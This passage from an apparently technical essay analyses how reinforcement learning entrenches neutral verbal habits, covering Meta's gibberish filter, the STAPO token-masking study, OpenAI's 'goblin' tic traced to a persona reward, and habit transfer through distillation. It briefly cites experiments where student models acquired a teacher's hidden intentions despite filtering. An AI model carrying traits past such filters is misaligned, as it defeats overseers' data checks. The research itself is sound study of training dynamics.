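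Reinforcing successful gibberish can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the model succeeds on 50 percent of clean attempts but only 30 percent of attempts with gibberish. Under the one-logit rule, the expected change is proportional to 0.3 − 0.5, so gibberish should become rarer even though training reinforces every success that contains it. Something else must have offset this effect. The model may have learned to recover from gibberish, which would leave its frequency to random drift. Gibberish may also have been hitchhiking, if it was more common in long, persistent attempts that succeeded more often on hard tasks.

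Meta's researchers stopped the increase in gibberish with a filter. It rejected any rollout in which the model had chosen a token from roughly the rarest fifth of the vocabulary with a probability below about one in 950,000. If rejected rollouts were left out of training entirely, the filter removed failures as well as successes, and its effect suggests that rollouts with gibberish had, on balance, been making gibberish more common. A KL penalty might also have slowed the increase, but Meta didn't use one.

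### Masking rare tokens

In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental reinforcement in individual tokens. They call a token "spurious" if it contributes almost nothing to a correct answer but receives an unusually large positive update because the whole response earned a reward. They can't observe a token's contribution directly, so they look for very unlikely tokens in correct responses, at points where the model's probabilities were concentrated on a few options. In one of their examples, the model wrote "calculation" after "Here is a Python" even though it gave "program" a probability of 52 percent and "calculation" only 0.02 percent.

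Such a token gets a large update because the model had strongly expected something else. Let π be the probability of the token the model wrote, and w its weight in the update, which is essentially the advantage. The squared size of the update to the logits is

w²(1 − 2π + the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens).

An unlikely token produces a squared gradient norm, measured at the logits, of about 2w² if another token has nearly all the probability and about w² if the probability is spread over many tokens, where w is the weight on the token's update. In training, spurious tokens had gradients 16.7 percent larger on average than likely tokens at points where the model was uncertain.

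Liu and colleagues then masked spurious tokens, which left only about one token in 10,000 out of the update. They tested this on Qwen3 models of three sizes with six sets of mathematics problems. The first two columns of results below compare the masked training with JustRL, the recipe they had modified. The last column gives the gain when the models could not choose very unlikely tokens during testing.

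| Model size (parameters) | Average accuracy without masking | Average accuracy with masking | Gain when testing excludes unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 29.2 percent | 38.2 percent | 1.8 points |
| 8 billion | 50.7 percent | 58.8 percent | 3.8 points |
| 14 billion | 55.7 percent | 64.4 percent | 1.6 points |

The paper's main figure, an average improvement of 7.13 percent, is a relative gain over the best competing method at each size. In percentage points, those gains were 4.5, 1.1 and 3.6.

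Most of the masked models' gain over JustRL disappeared when testing excluded unlikely tokens. The unmasked models had apparently become prone to writing such tokens, and masking prevented this. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, and also found that JustRL's entropy often rose out of control, while entropy stayed steady with masking.

This is better evidence than the reports of odd wording, because Liu and colleagues changed one part of training and compared the results. But besides removing accidental reinforcement, masking also discourages unlikely tokens. Suppose an unlikely token doesn't affect reward and the model succeeds half the time. Without masking, the token's positive and negative updates cancel on average. Masking removes the positive updates and keeps the negative ones, so training makes the token less likely. The improvement could come from this effect, even if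 accidental reinforcement of these tokens had done no harm. Masking the same tokens in both correct and incorrect responses would help separate the two effects.

The size of the updates doesn't explain the improvement either. If one token in 10,000 has a gradient 17 percent larger than usual, those tokens supply only about 0.012 percent of the total. Some of these tokens may also be useful. The most frequently masked ones included "Wait" and "But," which can introduce a correction, and masking every unlikely token made the models worse than the baseline.

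The share of spurious tokens peaked at about 0.03 percent early in training and then stayed mostly below 0.01 percent. This drop doesn't show that accidentally reinforced behaviors fade, because the training was already suppressing spurious tokens. Also, only unlikely tokens count as spurious, so a token that had become a habit would no longer be included.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 while checking complaints about the model's overfamiliar tone, but didn't find it especially alarming. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4.

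This time OpenAI traced many of the goblin mentions to "Nerdy," a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language but didn't mention goblins.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Because this misplaced reward favored the creature words, the expected effect of training was to increase their use, and another training run would probably have produced the same habit. The case therefore does not support the view that random drift turns harmless accidents into habits.

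The habit also appeared where OpenAI had not rewarded it. The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, yet goblin mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. The one-logit model may explain why. If 4 percent of Nerdy responses and 0.1 percent of other responses mention goblins, and shared weights raise both logits by 1, the frequencies become about 10 percent and 0.27 percent. These are about 2.5 and 2.7 times their old levels. The increase outside Nerdy is only about 0.17 percentage points, but it applies to far more responses.

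OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in its supervised fine-tuning data, and added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

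The habit outlasted the personality OpenAI had created the reward for. GPT-5.5's training began so early that it may have included the faulty reward as well as the old outputs, and OpenAI doesn't separate their effects.

### How a habit passes to later models

OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a style, some rewarded outputs contain a verbal tic, and the tic becomes more common. Developers then use the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic more common still. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* calls this "direct inertia," where a behavior passes from one model to the next without anyone choosing to keep it. It can happen when companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful reasoning and mix it into the next model's training.

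Selecting successful outputs doesn't remove a neutral habit. If a phrase appears in 10 percent of outputs and has no effect on success, it also appears in about 10 percent of the successful ones. A habit correlated with success becomes more common. If outputs with the phrase succeed 60 percent of the time and others 50 percent, the phrase appears in 0.06/(0.06 + 0.45), or about 12 percent, of successful outputs. After three rounds of selection, it would appear in 16 percent.

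Examples from other sources dilute the habit. Suppose each new model uses the phrase as often as its training examples do, and the phrase never appears in the examples from other sources. If half the examples come from the previous model, a frequency of 10 percent falls to 1.25 percent after three generations. If 90 percent do, it falls only to 7.3 percent. A KL penalty wouldn't speed up the decline, because each new model's reference policy has already learned the habit from the old outputs.

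Meta used such a loop for the Code World Model. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, selected the best software-engineering rollouts and fine-tuned the original checkpoint on them. The selection criteria included being long, passing every test and containing no tool errors. Meta repeated this over three main rounds, discarding the old rollouts each time. The fine-tuned model's success rate on a standard set of software problems rose from 30 to 37 to 43 percent. The selection also reduced some habits that reinforcement learning had failed to remove, such as making editing mistakes. But it would have let through any harmless verbal habit, and the preference for long rollouts would have favored habits common in them.

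Reinforcement learning may not erase what a model inherits in this way. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning that mattered little to the answer before training tended to matter little afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40. How well an outside model could find the answer from the reasoning alone also tended to persist, with a correlation of 0.62. Fine-tuning on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning substantially improved both measures, so developers can pass on good habits in the same way.

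Changing a cue may also weaken habits that a model learned before reinforcement learning. Early versions of Meta's Code World Model began reinforcement learning with long reasoning and improved slowly. When Meta replaced the special markers around the reasoning with plain-text tags, responses became shorter, entropy started higher and final performance improved significantly. The model could still use what it had learned from earlier training examples, but the new tags apparently made it less likely to copy the examples' style.

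Forethought argues that direct inertia can occur even when companies select these outputs for being correct, because correct outputs can still carry a model's attitudes. It cites experiments in which a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, a student picked up its teacher's fondness for something despite a filter designed to catch signs of it. Deleting every "goblin" from the training data might therefore not remove the playful style that produced the word. Forethought still expects narrow, easily noticed habits to be fairly easy to remove with contrary examples, and broad attitudes to be harder. The goblins were very easy to notice, but OpenAI took months to find their source.

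Participants in the discussion of o3's wording suspected a similar inheritance. One conjectured that OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models on o3's reasoning to save time. Another added that too many of o3's transcripts were odd for filtering to have produced a clean set. The models may also resemble each other because they share a base model. Inheritance alone can't explain every oddity, however. According to figures quoted in the discussion, non-Latin script made up 0.016 percent of reasoning tokens for GPT-5 and 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2, but 0.55 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Many of the foreign words fitted the meaning of the surrounding English, so they could be neutral, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops.

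### Why comparison runs are necessary

People notice a verbal habit because it has become common, which makes chance hard to rule out. If random drift changed the logits of a thousand rare, reward-neutral words with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 20 of them would become at least 2.75 times as common, which is the size of the first rise in "goblin." The rise alone could therefore have been luck, but the comparison of reward scores makes that unlikely.

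Without such a comparison, researchers would need to repeat the training from the same starting model. If a neutral word had risen by luck, it would have only about a 1 in 32 chance of rising in all of five further runs. A consistent rise would point to reward, shared weights or a biased update, and a run without the suspected reward could then test whether that reward was responsible. Successive releases can't replace these repeated runs, because GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may share training data and methods, so three rises in a row may all come from one event.

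Even a comparison run may not show where a habit came from. Yu and colleagues trained models to answer directly and found that some reasoning was unnecessary, but the comparison did not show whether that reasoning had spread by luck, had once been useful, or had been there from the start.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a habit into a model themselves, because they then know where the habit came from. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) took this approach to study how fine-tuned habits carry over to new contexts. Its researchers sampled 10,000 user requests and had a small model answer them under instructions always to include a goblin. When asked the time in Perth, for example, the model offered some ancient goblin wisdom. The researchers kept only the answers that included a goblin.

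A similar dataset could test whether accidentally reinforced habits fade. Researchers could fine-tune a model until it mentions goblins in half its answers, then train many copies on mathematics with a reward that ignores goblins. If the copies ended up mentioning goblins at widely different rates, that would suggest random drift. If mentions fell in nearly every copy, then probably either the habit indirectly reduced its reward or something else in the training suppressed it.
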